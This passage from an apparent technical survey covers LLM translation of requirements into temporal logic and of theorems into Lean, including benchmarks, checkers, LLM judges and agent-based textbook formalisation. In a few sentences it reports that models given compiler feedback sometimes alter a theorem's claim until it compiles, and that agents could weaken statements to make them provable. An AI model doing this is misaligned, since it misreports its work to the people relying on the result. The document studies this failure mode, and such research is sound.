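1. Lifting replaces the phrases that stand for atomic propositions with placeholders: "Always either prop_1 or prop_2."
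2. Translation turns the lifted sentence into a formula: G(prop_1 ∨ prop_2).
3. Grounding connects each placeholder to a condition in the robot's own vocabulary. Here prop_1 becomes "idle" and prop_2 becomes "search(wine_glass)".
4. Verification tests whether the finished formula holds on a trace or in a model of the system.

A language model that lifts a requirement by rewriting the sentence can change more than the propositions it is meant to replace. English, Simon and colleagues (2025) show in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* that GPT-4o can drop the word "eventually" while inserting the placeholders, which changes the meaning of the requirement. Their system, GraFT, instead gives each word a number, using 0 for words outside any proposition and the proposition's own number for words that belong to one. GraFT therefore cannot alter the sentence,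 and it can give "it" and "there" the same numbers as the phrases they refer to.

In 2023, Matthias Cosler and colleagues published nl2spec, an influential system that focuses on the translation step and leaves the user to name the propositions. Its language model returns a formula along with a list that pairs parts of the sentence with parts of the formula. In one example, two grants must not hold at the same time until something allows it. The list might pair the first half of this requirement with ¬(g0 ∧ g1) and the second half with "U allowed". If a pair is wrong, the user corrects it and the model translates the whole sentence again with the correction in its prompt.

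According to Andresel and colleagues, nl2spec translated 44.4% of 36 difficult sentences correctly at the first attempt with Codex, an early OpenAI model. With a user's corrections, it translated 86.1% correctly, but the user had to know enough linear temporal logic (LTL) to recognise a bad fragment of a translation.

English, Walker and colleagues built VLTL-Bench, a test set with a correct answer for every step. Given perfectly lifted sentences, a small fine-tuned model translated all of them correctly. Grounding was much harder for the three OpenAI models they tried. The best one grounded every phrase correctly in 69% of the search and rescue sentences, 51% of the traffic light sentences and 13% of the warehouse sentences, where "long chair" has to be matched to "bench". With the best components for each step, the complete process succeeded for 54%, 60% and 46% of the sentences in these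 domains, in the same order.

Those last figures are probably too high. They nearly match the proportion of formulas that accepted one sample trace and rejected another, a much weaker test than equivalence to the right formula. It would also be surprising if 46% of the warehouse formulas were right when at most 13% of the sentences had correct grounding.

### Why the scores range from 28% to 100%

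Two studies appear to disagree about how well models translate requirements. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices, and found that 27.8% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six general-purpose models translate fifteen requirements from real software documents, five times each. The success rate per attempt ranged from 63% for GPT-5-mini to 83% for GPT-5.2.

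The table compares these with other results. The last three rows are from Schön and colleagues, who tested two late-2026 frontier models on instructions for robots.

| Test | Input | Best score | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLTL-Bench, translation step | Lifted sentences from 43 templates | 100%, fine-tuned T5 | Equivalence to one reference |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Requirements with definitions of the propositions | 27.8%, fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | Equivalence to one reference |
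| Newcomb and Ochoa | Requirements from real documents | 83%, GPT-5.2 | Judgement by hand |
| Open APs | Instructions naming numbered places and objects | 91.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 | Equivalence to one reference |
| Unseen Patterns | Nested statements about five colours | 74.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 | Equivalence to one reference |
| Mine Rover | Paraphrased commands of eleven kinds | 97.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 | Equivalence to one reference |

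Repeated sentence patterns explain some of the high scores. VLTL-Bench uses 43 templates, 36 of which came from nl2spec's test sentences. Andresel and colleagues report that an earlier fine-tuned T5 model translated only 5.5% of nl2spec's 36 difficult sentences correctly. The later model most likely reached 100% because it had trained on sentences with the same structure.

Andresel and colleagues found a similar effect in their own system, LTLGuard, which looks up similar examples and adds them to the prompt. With a 14-billion-parameter open model, it scored 75.0% on the 36 difficult sentences. Fifteen of these sentences shared their structure with an example in LTLGuard's collection, and without those examples the system scored 50.0%.

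Scores also depend on what counts as correct. When Andresel and colleagues accepted other plausible readings of a sentence, the 50.0% rose to 63.9%. One sentence says that c eventually holds whenever "a and b do not hold". In the reference formula this means that a and b are not both true, while in LTLGuard's it means that both are false. Newcomb and Ochoa used their own translations only as a guide and accepted any formula they judged right, which partly explains the higher scores they report. Their sample is also small, so each requirement counts for almost 7% of a model's score.

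The models tested in these studies are also old, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Quansah and Bonnah compared their system with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, which scored between 12.9% and 15.4% with five examples in the prompt. The VLTL-Bench experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Until someone tests a frontier model on Quansah and Bonnah's requirements, it will be unclear how far the low scores are due to weak models and how far to difficult or ambiguous requirements.

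Schön and colleagues provide the best evidence on frontier models, although they ran each model only once per test and used GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 88.5%, 73.3% and 96.2% on the three tests, close behind Claude Opus 5.5 on each. Neither model was fine-tuned. The Mine Rover commands are the easiest to translate because they combine a limited number of patterns and the rover's 36 propositions are fixed in advance. A perfect score on Open APs may be impossible because typing errors and inconsistent names affect nearly 2% of the sentences.

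Unseen Patterns is a less natural test. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) describes producing its English by applying fixed templates to formulas, so that G A becomes "always A holds" and A U B becomes "A holds until B holds". People checked a selection of the results for faithfulness, but nested templates can still produce ambiguous sentences. "Always red holds until blue holds" could mean G(red U blue), which requires blue to occur again and again, or (G red) U blue, which is true if blue holds at moment 0. Some of the 26% of Claude Opus 5.5's translations that were marked wrong may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

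A much smaller model can come close to these results on narrow tasks. Schön and colleagues fine-tuned a 421-million-parameter classifier to choose answers to fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one. An ordinary program then assembles the formula from the answers. The system scored 95.4% on the Mine Rover commands, taking about a second for each on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. A version that builds the formula one level at a time scored 66.3% on Unseen Patterns.

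### Mistakes that remain after checking

Quansah and Bonnah's system, NeuroNL2LTL, applies three automatic checks to every formula. A parser checks the syntax. Spot then checks that at least one trace satisfies the formula, because otherwise no system could meet it, and that at least one trace violates it, because otherwise the formula would be trivial and rule nothing out. A repair program tries to fix formulas that fail, and the system rejects any that the program cannot fix.

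In total, 93.7% of the outputs were well-formed and 86.2% passed all three checks, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. Quansah and Bonnah estimate that 71.6% of the wrong formulas passed every check, but their overall pass rate suggests the true figure is about 81%.

They examined 100 of the undetected errors by hand. The most common kind, at 41%, was an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula. For example, the model might write (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Suppose only p and q are true at moment 0 and nothing is true afterwards. The first formula is false, because p U q is true at moment 0 and r is not. The second is true, because p is true at moment 0 and q → r becomes true at moment 1. Both formulas are well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial.

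Another 28% of the errors confused one temporal operator with another, most often weak until with until. Missing operators can be just as hard to detect. In one test, LTLGuard translated the requirement that p and q should not both be true as ¬(p ∧ q), without "always". That formula passes all three checks but applies only to moment 0.

Grammar-constrained output prevents syntax errors. At each step, a parser works out which tokens could continue a valid formula, and the system sets the probability of every other token to zero. After "(p U", for instance, the model can write a proposition or "not", but not a closing bracket. GraFT in this way reduces the choice from about 32,000 tokens to at most 20. It applies the same restriction during training so that the model does not have to learn to avoid invalid tokens.

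The grammar constraint has little effect on meaning, since it allows both U (until) and W (weak until) in the same place. In LTLGuard's tests with four small open models, adding the grammar to the prompt and enforcing it raised Mistral-Nemo-12B's share of well-formed formulas from 51.4% to 85.7%, but the share with the right meaning fell slightly, from 31.4% to 27.1%. Adding similar examples to the prompt as well raised the share with the right meaning to 67.1%.

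Training a model to pass the checks seems more useful than the checks themselves. NeuroNL2LTL earned a reward during training for each formula that parsed and passed Spot's two tests. With this stage, 27.8% of formulas had the right meaning, compared with 18.2% without it, although the reward never depended on whether the meaning was right.

Checks can detect more when they cover several requirements at once. Andresel and colleagues gave LTLGuard three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. It translated them into G(request → F granted), G ¬granted and F request. No trace satisfies all three, so the checker reported a conflict. When the researchers reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the system mistranslated it as G ¬request, which means that no request is ever made. That formula also conflicts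 with the third requirement, so an engineer who investigated the conflict would find the mistranslation.

The third requirement is essential because, without it, a trace with no requests satisfies the other two, whether or not the translation is right. A program contract is vacuously satisfied in the same way when no call can meet its precondition.

Some serious errors don't create a conflict or a trivial formula. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements permits a manual override except under two conditions. The six models translated it correctly in 17% of attempts. A typical formula stated that if neither condition holds, the override is permitted at the next moment. It left out the point of the requirement, a second implication stating that if either condition holds, the override is not permitted.

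An engineer who can't read LTL could still notice this error from an example. Two LTL formulas are equivalent if no trace satisfies one and violates the other. A solver can always decide whether they are equivalent, although no algorithm can do this for mathematical statements in general. When two candidate formulas are not equivalent, the solver can produce a trace that separates them, which gives the engineer a concrete question to answer, such as whether an override during a special condition is acceptable, or whether the alarm may sound forever. Andresel and colleagues describe a 2025 tool, LLMon, that uses separating traces in this way. The method works only if the right formula is among the candidates.

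### Hardware assertions

Chip designers write assertions about circuits in closely related languages. These include the IEEE standard PSL, which Hahn and colleagues note is based on LTL, and the assertion language within SystemVerilog, a widely used hardware description language. These languages usually measure time in clock cycles, so a small difference in notation can change the requirement. In SystemVerilog, "request |-> grant" requires a grant in the same cycle as the request, while "request |=> grant" requires it in the next. Both compile, and a language model given "a grant follows each request" could reasonably write either. A simulator or model checker will expose the wrong choice if the circuit behaves differently, but the engineer must still work out whether the circuit or the assertion is at fault. Either assertion also passes vacuously on a circuit that never receives a request,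 so a pass is informative only if requests occur.

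## Faithful formal statements of mathematical theorems

In statement autoformalisation, a language model translates only the statement of a theorem into Lean and leaves the proof as "sorry". The result has to compile and be faithful, meaning that it makes the same claim as its source. Mistranslations are harder to find in mathematics than in LTL, because no solver can always decide whether two mathematical statements are equivalent.

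A theorem usually has several faithful formal statements, because Lean often offers more than one way to describe the same object. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) therefore call a new statement faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing the theorem. Provable equivalence is a much weaker condition than it sounds.

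### Three versions of one theorem

The extreme value theorem states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 including both endpoints. Here is a faithful Lean version, adapted from an example by Mohammad and Sheikh.

```lean
theorem attains_max (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hc : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
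    (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

The conclusion is that K contains a point x such that f(y) is at most f(x) for every y in K. Two small changes give statements that also compile.

| Version | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| As above | True, and the intended theorem | – |
| Without the hypothesis that K is nonempty | False | The empty set is compact but has no point where f could attain a maximum |
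| With the conclusion ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x | True but trivial | For each y, take x = y |

Swapping the quantifiers makes the theorem trivial. The new conclusion holds even for f(x) = x on the open interval from 0 to 1, where f has no maximum.

The version without "nonempty" is the more literal translation, since the English sentence doesn't mention that condition. Mathematicians leave it out because nobody would apply the theorem to an empty set, so a translator has to know to add it.

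Kevin Buzzard deliberately misstates Fermat's Last Theorem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

A Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that a^n + b^n ≠ c^n for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n > 2 looks right but is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

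Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, sort translation errors into 28 categories, which they group under three headings:

- Semantic errors change the mathematics. Examples are swapped quantifiers, a wrong exponent, or confusing an upper bound with a maximum that the function attains.
- Constraint errors misstate the conditions under which the claim holds, as when a hypothesis is missing or a variable has the wrong range.
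- Implementation errors arise where Lean computes something different from what the notation normally means. For natural numbers, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0.

An implementation error can be very hard to spot. For example, the equation (a − b) + b = a fails over Lean's natural numbers when a = 3 and b = 5, because 3 − 5 is defined as 0 and the left side is therefore 5.

### From recurrent networks to agents

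In *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics*, Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018) trained recurrent networks, then the standard architecture for machine translation. Hardly any pairs of informal and formal statements existed, so they used a program to turn about a million sentences from the proof assistant Mizar into LaTeX, and trained the networks to reverse the process. The best network reproduced 65.7% of the test sentences exactly, although 54.3% of the test sentences also appeared in the training data. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) replaced this training with a few worked examples in the prompt of Codex, which translated 38 of 150 competition problems (25.3%) perfectly into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. Codex often failed to connect a phrase such as "the greatest possible value"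 with the right Isabelle function. Its translations were still useful for training a prover, because a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem is still a valid proof. Training the prover on the proofs it found for these translations raised its success rate on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, from 29.6% to 35.2%.

Some current systems, such as Herald and Kimina-Autoformalizer, are translators in the same sense. They are language models fine-tuned to turn informal statements into Lean. A model that translates in one attempt has to recall the exact names in Mathlib, and when it fails to recall one, it tends to generate a plausible name that does not exist. The model can use library search to check whether a name exists and what kind of object it refers to, and compiler feedback to revise its statement until Lean accepts it.

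In *LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026), feedback from Lean improved compilation much more than faithfulness. The paper tested several systems on all 1,966 exercises in a graduate algebra textbook. With one attempt per exercise, GPT-5 wrote at least some Lean that compiled for 44.1% of them. OpenAI's coding agent, which uses GPT-5 and saw Lean's errors, reached 95.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the meaning of every file, whether or not it compiled, and rated 45.1% of GPT-5's files and 51.2% of the agent's as faithful.

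### Compiler feedback and wrong statements

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) used a factorial experiment to separate the effects of these tools. They tested GPT-5.2 with every combination of drafts from Herald, search and feedback from Lean, from none to all three, making eight versions of the system. Each version translated the same 227 statements from university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra. A translation was accepted if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

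| Tools | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| Drafts | 28.6% | 24.7% | 4.0% |
| Search | 48.0% | 35.2% | 12.8% |
| Drafts and search | 53.3% | 37.0% | 16.3% |
| Feedback | 89.4% | 55.9% | 33.5% |
| Feedback and drafts | 91.2% | 53.7% | 37.4% |
| Feedback and search | 83.3% | 58.1% | 25.1% |
| All three | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5% |

Averaged over the other tools, feedback raised the compilation rate by 49.3 percentage points and the acceptance rate by 27.2. The 22.1-point difference came from additional statements that compiled but failed the test of meaning. With no other tools, feedback increased the number of compiling statements from 54 to 203, but the share of them that were accepted fell from 83% to 63%.

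This happens because Lean's error messages describe whatever stops the statement from compiling, and the model can fix that either by expressing the same claim correctly or by changing the claim. The experiment also did little to prevent the second. The prompt asked the model to check faithfulness before finishing, but the run ended as soon as Lean reported success. Difficulty probably plays a part too, since feedback lets the model compile hard statements that would otherwise have failed. Among runs with feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 or more.

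One of the textbook statements is that a nonempty set of n × n matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The textbook implicitly assumes that the matrices are invertible. The agent's Lean version looks like a word-for-word translation, but it is false because it omits this assumption. Mathlib's inverse has to be defined for every matrix, and it returns the zero matrix for those that aren't invertible. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every hypothesis without containing the identity.

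In another statement, one of the conditions is that an analytic function g sends every loop in a region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The Lean version began "for every loop" but never used that loop again. It required only that some suitable loop exist at the image point, which is always true because a loop that stays at that point qualifies.

When the model already had feedback, search reduced the number of compiling but rejected statements from 76 to 57, while acceptances rose only from 127 to 132. This net gain of five reflects 30 statements that became acceptable and 25 that stopped being so. Herald's drafts made no measurable difference to acceptance.

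The judges wrongly rejected some translations. The agent with all three tools produced 67 statements that compiled but that the judges rejected. Three mathematical reviewers read all of them, and a majority of the reviewers found 54 wrong. Those 54 account for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points that the judges had counted as errors.

Newer models need the tools much less. With one attempt per statement and no tools, GPT-6 Astra produced Lean that compiled for 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5 for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements from each, compared with 20.7% of its own one-shot translations. The textbooks are public, so the statements may be in the newer models' training data. Zhang and colleagues also used no research mathematics, which the low ShadowBench scores suggest is harder to translate.

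### Proof of equivalence to a reference

If an expert has already written a reference version in Lean, a prover can try to show that the new statement and the reference imply each other. Even a successful proof doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing, because any two proved theorems imply each other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". A prover can derive either one from the other by ignoring the assumption and citing Mathlib's proof of the conclusion.

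The swapped version of the extreme value theorem passes in the same way. It follows from the real theorem, and the real theorem follows from any statement because it is already proved, so the trivial statement is faithful by Mohammad and Sheikh's definition. A better prover makes the problem worse because it can prove more unrelated statements outright. A weaker prover makes the opposite mistake and fails to prove that two versions with the same meaning are equivalent.

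Earlier tests, BEq and BEq+, restrict how the prover may search and look for the name of the assumed statement in the proof. Li and colleagues found proofs that name the assumption without needing it. Their own test, SemantEq, restricts what the proof may do. Each statement has to turn into the other through a chain of permitted steps:

- rearranging the logic, such as changing the order of hypotheses;
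- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library;
- adding a variable or substituting a value for one;
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping part of the conclusion.

A program then inspects the complete proof that Lean checked, including steps that Lean's automation filled in. Among other checks, it removes the assumed statement and tests whether the proof still works. If the proof still works, the program rejects it because the assumption contributed nothing.

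On 1,303 pairs of undergraduate statements, SemantEq found 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and accepted no non-equivalent pairs. BEq+ found 61.8% of the equivalent pairs, and 95.8% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. On 100 non-equivalent pairs that Li and colleagues chose or built to be deceptive, BEq+ accepted 54 and SemantEq accepted none.

GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote proofs for SemantEq to audit. When the prompt allowed shortcuts, the model proved both directions for about two in five of 104 non-equivalent pairs. Lean correctly accepted these proofs as valid, but SemantEq's audit rejected all of them. On 407 equivalent pairs, the audit accepted the model's proofs for up to 330, compared with 266 for SemantEq's own search. A stronger prover can only help, because the rules for accepting a proof stay the same.

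The figure of 65.6% is somewhat flattering. Li and colleagues reviewed the benchmark's labels and changed 102 pairs from equivalent to non-equivalent, 88 of which they had selected for review partly because SemantEq did not accept them. A person made every final decision, and many of the original labels may well have been wrong, but a review that concentrates on one system's misses is likely to favour that system. With the original labels, SemantEq found 51.4% and BEq+ 48.8%, so SemantEq's lead is about the same as with the revised labels. SemantEq also depends on a correct reference.

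Mohammad and Sheikh try to check translations without a reference. They report a pilot in which 19% of one autoformaliser's translations of graduate-level analysis compiled but differed in meaning from the source. In their method, a language model writes test statements, some of which should follow from the original theorem and some of which should not. Lean then tries to derive each one from the translation. For the extreme value theorem, a test statement that should follow might be that every continuous function on the closed interval from 0 to 1 has a maximum.

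The method detected 89.6% of the drifted translations in a test set of artificial errors and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. At a similar false-alarm rate, a language-model judge detected 63.3%, a test of whether the statement could be proved detected 41.2%, and compilation alone detected 11.4%. (The paper's abstract gives 41.2% for compilation, apparently by mistake.) Using the method to choose among four candidate translations, and to request another attempt when all four scored badly, cut the drift rate in an autoformaliser's output from 19.4% to 10.3%.

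In principle, though, this method has the same weakness as proof in both directions. Everything that follows from the extreme value theorem is true and provable, so it also follows from the swapped version. Test statements that should not follow are unprovable, so they don't follow from the swapped version either. With a perfect prover, the swapped version would therefore pass every test. The method can catch such a statement only because its prover stops after 30 seconds, and it may catch fewer as provers improve.

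### Language-model judges

Most projects have no reference translation and ask a language model whether the translation is right. Some first translate the Lean back into English, so that the judge can compare two English sentences. Wang and colleagues warn that this step can hide the error. For example, a model that reads a slightly wrong version of a famous theorem may write out the correct version instead.

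Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared a back-translation judge with Lean experts on miniF2F. Herald, with up to 128 attempts at each problem, translated 97.5% of the test problems correctly according to the judge and 62.7% according to the experts. For Kimina-Autoformalizer, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

This comparison probably makes the judge look worse than it was. The experts graded only the first attempt that compiled, whereas the judge apparently had up to 128 chances to approve one. When Herald had a single attempt, the judge was stricter than the experts, approving 49.6% to their 55.3%. The result still shows a risk of repeated sampling. Unlike a sound verifier, a language-model judge sometimes accepts a wrong translation, and each extra attempt is another chance for that to happen.

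Wang and colleagues trained a small judge model, FormalRx-8B, on correct translations and on copies to which another model had added errors. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88. This is only slightly above the 0.86 that a program would score by calling every pair wrong, since about three quarters of the test pairs were wrong translations. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.86 by calling almost every pair wrong. On a separate set of errors that people had found in existing benchmarks, FormalRx-8B scored 0.60 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.74.

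FormalRx-8B is more useful for diagnosis. It correctly located the faulty part of the statement in 75.0% of cases, and it scored 0.71 at naming the category of error, compared with 0.48 for the best general-purpose model. Part of that lead comes from training on the same kind of inserted errors. The categories are difficult for other systems too. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 1* (Vu, Nguyen and Luong, 2026) describes an entry in a public competition on this benchmark. The entry corrected 77% of statements but scored only 0.34 overall.

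Judges can also become outdated. Zhang and colleagues checked their two judges on 59 cases from Aristotle, a separate formal reasoning system, and the verdicts matched the human majority in 91.5% of them. People confirmed 95.7% of the acceptances but only 76.9% of the rejections.

GPT-5.2 then rejected 54 compiling translations by the two newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these with the help of Lean and found only four real errors. Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and on cases with human labels the same review had missed about one in six errors. However, Lean proofs, which don't depend on any reviewer, showed that the two statements were equivalent in nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently. GPT-5.2 gave grades of 10 and 2 to a pair that was essentially identical.

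The rejections became so unreliable because unfaithful statements became rarer, which matters even if the judge's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30 of every 100 compiling statements are unfaithful, it rejects 27 of those and 7 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1 in 100 is unfaithful, it has a 90% chance of rejecting that one but also rejects about 10 faithful ones, so only 8% of its rejections are correct. A score from an old judge may therefore seriously understate how well a new model translates. The newer models' true error rate is still unknown, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

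### Expert reading

Researchers usually treat an expert's verdict as the final standard, but it is slow to obtain. Before an exercise enters Lee and colleagues' dataset, one mathematician prepares the Lean statement and another reviews it. The team found this the most laborious part of the project, and had finished 430 of the 1,966 exercises.

Experts also disagree about whether some translations are faithful. Pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of Aristotle's translations. In one dispute, the source described a map between two groups as an injective homomorphism. The Lean translation included only injectivity, because the map's type already guaranteed that it was a homomorphism. Two reviewers rejected this as incomplete and the third accepted it. Either position is reasonable, since the dispute is about whether a statement has to include what its types already imply.

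In other disagreements, the majority of reviewers were wrong. Zhang and colleagues used Lean to show that at least three statements accepted by most reviewers were unfaithful. One omitted the hypothesis a ≤ b and was false without it. Reviewers of the CLEVER benchmark also missed many errors.

Some projects rely on one person to check machine-translated statements against the originals. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, took 50 of its Lean statements from an existing library. For problems the library had not formalised, one of the benchmark's creators compared each machine translation into Lean with the original.

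Some problems can't be translated directly because they ask a question. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. *FrontierMath Erdős* replaces the question with three conjectures, one for each value, so that a model has a definite statement to prove or disprove.

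### Trying to prove the statement

Trying to prove a formal statement can expose mistakes that readers overlook. The extreme value theorem cannot be proved without "nonempty", and a search for a counterexample should soon find the empty set. The swapped version can be proved in one line without using the hypotheses that K is compact and f is continuous, which strongly suggests that it misstates the theorem.

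The library behind most of the Erdős benchmark uses this method routinely. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes this library, which Google DeepMind maintains and which contains 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Automated provers try to prove and disprove them, and people who inspect the results mostly find misstatements. Contributors have corrected 291 misstatements so far, at least 83% of which were errors in translating an accurate source. The others include conditions that the source left unstated and mistakes in the source itself.

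Erdős problem 978 is an example of an incomplete source. The problem is whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If one such power divides every value of f, the answer is obviously no, and Erdős surely didn't mean to include that case. After several attempts to write the problem in Lean, its statement gained an explicit condition excluding this case and two restrictions on k.

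However, proof attempts miss many errors. A later audit of 100 statements from the collection found 14 unfaithful ones. Four could not be proved as written, so a prover's repeated failure might have exposed them. Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those had a trivial proof. The other seven differed slightly in meaning from the originals but were still reasonable problems and at least as hard, so neither a failed proof nor a suspiciously easy one would have revealed them.

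If a small mistake in a formal statement usually makes it false or trivial, a statement that needed a long and difficult proof is less likely to contain such a mistake. Buzzard applies this reasoning to a recent Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups. No person is known to have carefully checked its definitions, which run to thousands of lines, and Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

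### Misstated benchmarks

Researchers have used miniF2F to compare theorem provers since 2021. People wrote its 488 formal statements, and Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of them. Sixteen had been impossible to prove, for reasons such as missing brackets or the wrong Mathlib function.

Far more of the statements were too easy. Some included the answer that competitors had to find, added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative numbers when the original problem covered all real numbers. Ospanov and colleagues classed 36 problems in the validation half as excessively simplified. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL proved 26 of these in their simplified form, but only 7 once the statements matched the informal problems.

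Mistakes like these affect any claim that a system can solve competition problems from the English text. Kimina-Autoformalizer wrote the statements and Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote the proofs, and together they produced an accepted proof for 77.5% of the original test problems. The figure fell to 49.2% when Ospanov and colleagues gave no credit for proofs of oversimplified versions, which would earn a competitor few marks or none.

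A proof of a misstated theorem can still establish the intended result. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove Erdős problem 124 from its Lean statement in the *Formal Conjectures* collection. According to *Formal Conjectures*, that statement initially contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which made it weaker than the intended problem. Aristotle's proof never used the hypothesis, so the same argument also proved the statement without it.

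## Definitions, textbooks and large theorems

Most of the statements in the previous section used Mathlib's definitions, which people have reviewed. A book on a subject that Mathlib lacks needs new definitions, often hundreds of them, and every later theorem takes its meaning from them. Suppose a project on number theory began with this one:

```lean
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p
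```

A formal definition might call p prime when its only divisors are 1 and p. This definition compiles and is roughly what many people remember from school, but it makes 1 a prime number. The theorems that use it then change meaning in different ways, although their text stays the same.

| Theorem | Effect of counting 1 as prime |
|---|---|
| There are infinitely many primes | Still true |
| Every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order | False: 6 = 2 × 3 = 1 × 2 × 3 |
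| Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture) | Weaker: 8 = 1 + 7 now counts |

In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate a logic textbook into Lean. One of the book's rules of inference lets us conclude "everything has property P" from "y has property P", provided that no assumption mentions y. The book gives this condition at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Without the condition, we could infer "if y is even, then every number is even" from "if y is even, then y is even".

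Lean accepted the definition because it allows flawed rules to be defined. The problem appeared only when an agent kept failing to prove a later theorem and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the failure to the missing condition. In other cases, agents had worked around a wrong definition and built more statements on it, so the experts had to undo all of that work. They spent about six person-months on the book and rewrote roughly 30% of its major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

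Even an early lemma in the book, about the soundness of a proof system, depends on 79 Lean declarations. When Feng and colleagues gave models one item from the book at a time, with correct Lean code for everything it depended on, the best models formalised only 20.3% of the items. This score may somewhat understate the models' ability, since the test accepts only answers that Lean can automatically match to the reference.

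### How teams of agents divide a book

A textbook is too long for one agent to handle in a single session, so researchers divide the work among many. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M2F*, describe a fairly strict assembly line:

1. Split the text into blocks, such as one definition or one theorem.
2. Work out which blocks depend on which, and put them in order.
3. Write each block in Lean with "sorry" for any proof, and repair the code until the whole project compiles.
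4. Freeze the statements and fill in the proofs.

M2F keeps an edit only if Lean reports fewer errors or, in the last step, fewer missing proofs. In about three weeks, it turned 479 pages, mostly on real and convex analysis, into 153,853 lines of Lean and completed all 875 proofs it attempted. Freezing the theorem statements stops an agent from weakening them to make them provable, but it also preserves any that were too weak to begin with. An expert therefore compared each of the 875 statements with its source, and Wang and colleagues report that all of them passed.

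RepoProver is organised more like a software company. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran it on a graduate algebraic combinatorics textbook of more than 500 pages. "Sketcher" agents write the definitions and statements of a chapter, and "prover" agents fill in the proofs. One reviewing agent then compares each change with the book, and another judges the code. A change joins the shared version only if both approve and the project still compiles. Agents report problems in a folder of short text files. These reports led them, for example, to replace a placeholder definition with the real one and repair the proofs that used it.

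About 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 130,000 lines in a week and formalised all 340 target definitions and theorems. This cost about $100,000, or $300 per target. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that a team of human experts would have cost at least as much.

*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor system to 26 textbooks and lecture courses. The resulting library, ATLAS, has about 484,000 lines and covers 2,855 of 4,007 targets (71.3%). Coverage ranges from 98.9% for real analysis, which Mathlib already treats extensively, to 40.0% for the representations of Lie groups.

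In this system, a planning agent keeps a graph of tasks and assigns each task once its prerequisites are finished. If a worker agent fails, another agent studies the attempt and writes a guide that the next worker must read. A supervising process grades each target after every change and creates new tasks for those that fail. On one short book, with the same budget each time, the full system completed 77% of the targets, compared with 64% without replanning, 57% without the guides and 51% without the supervising process.

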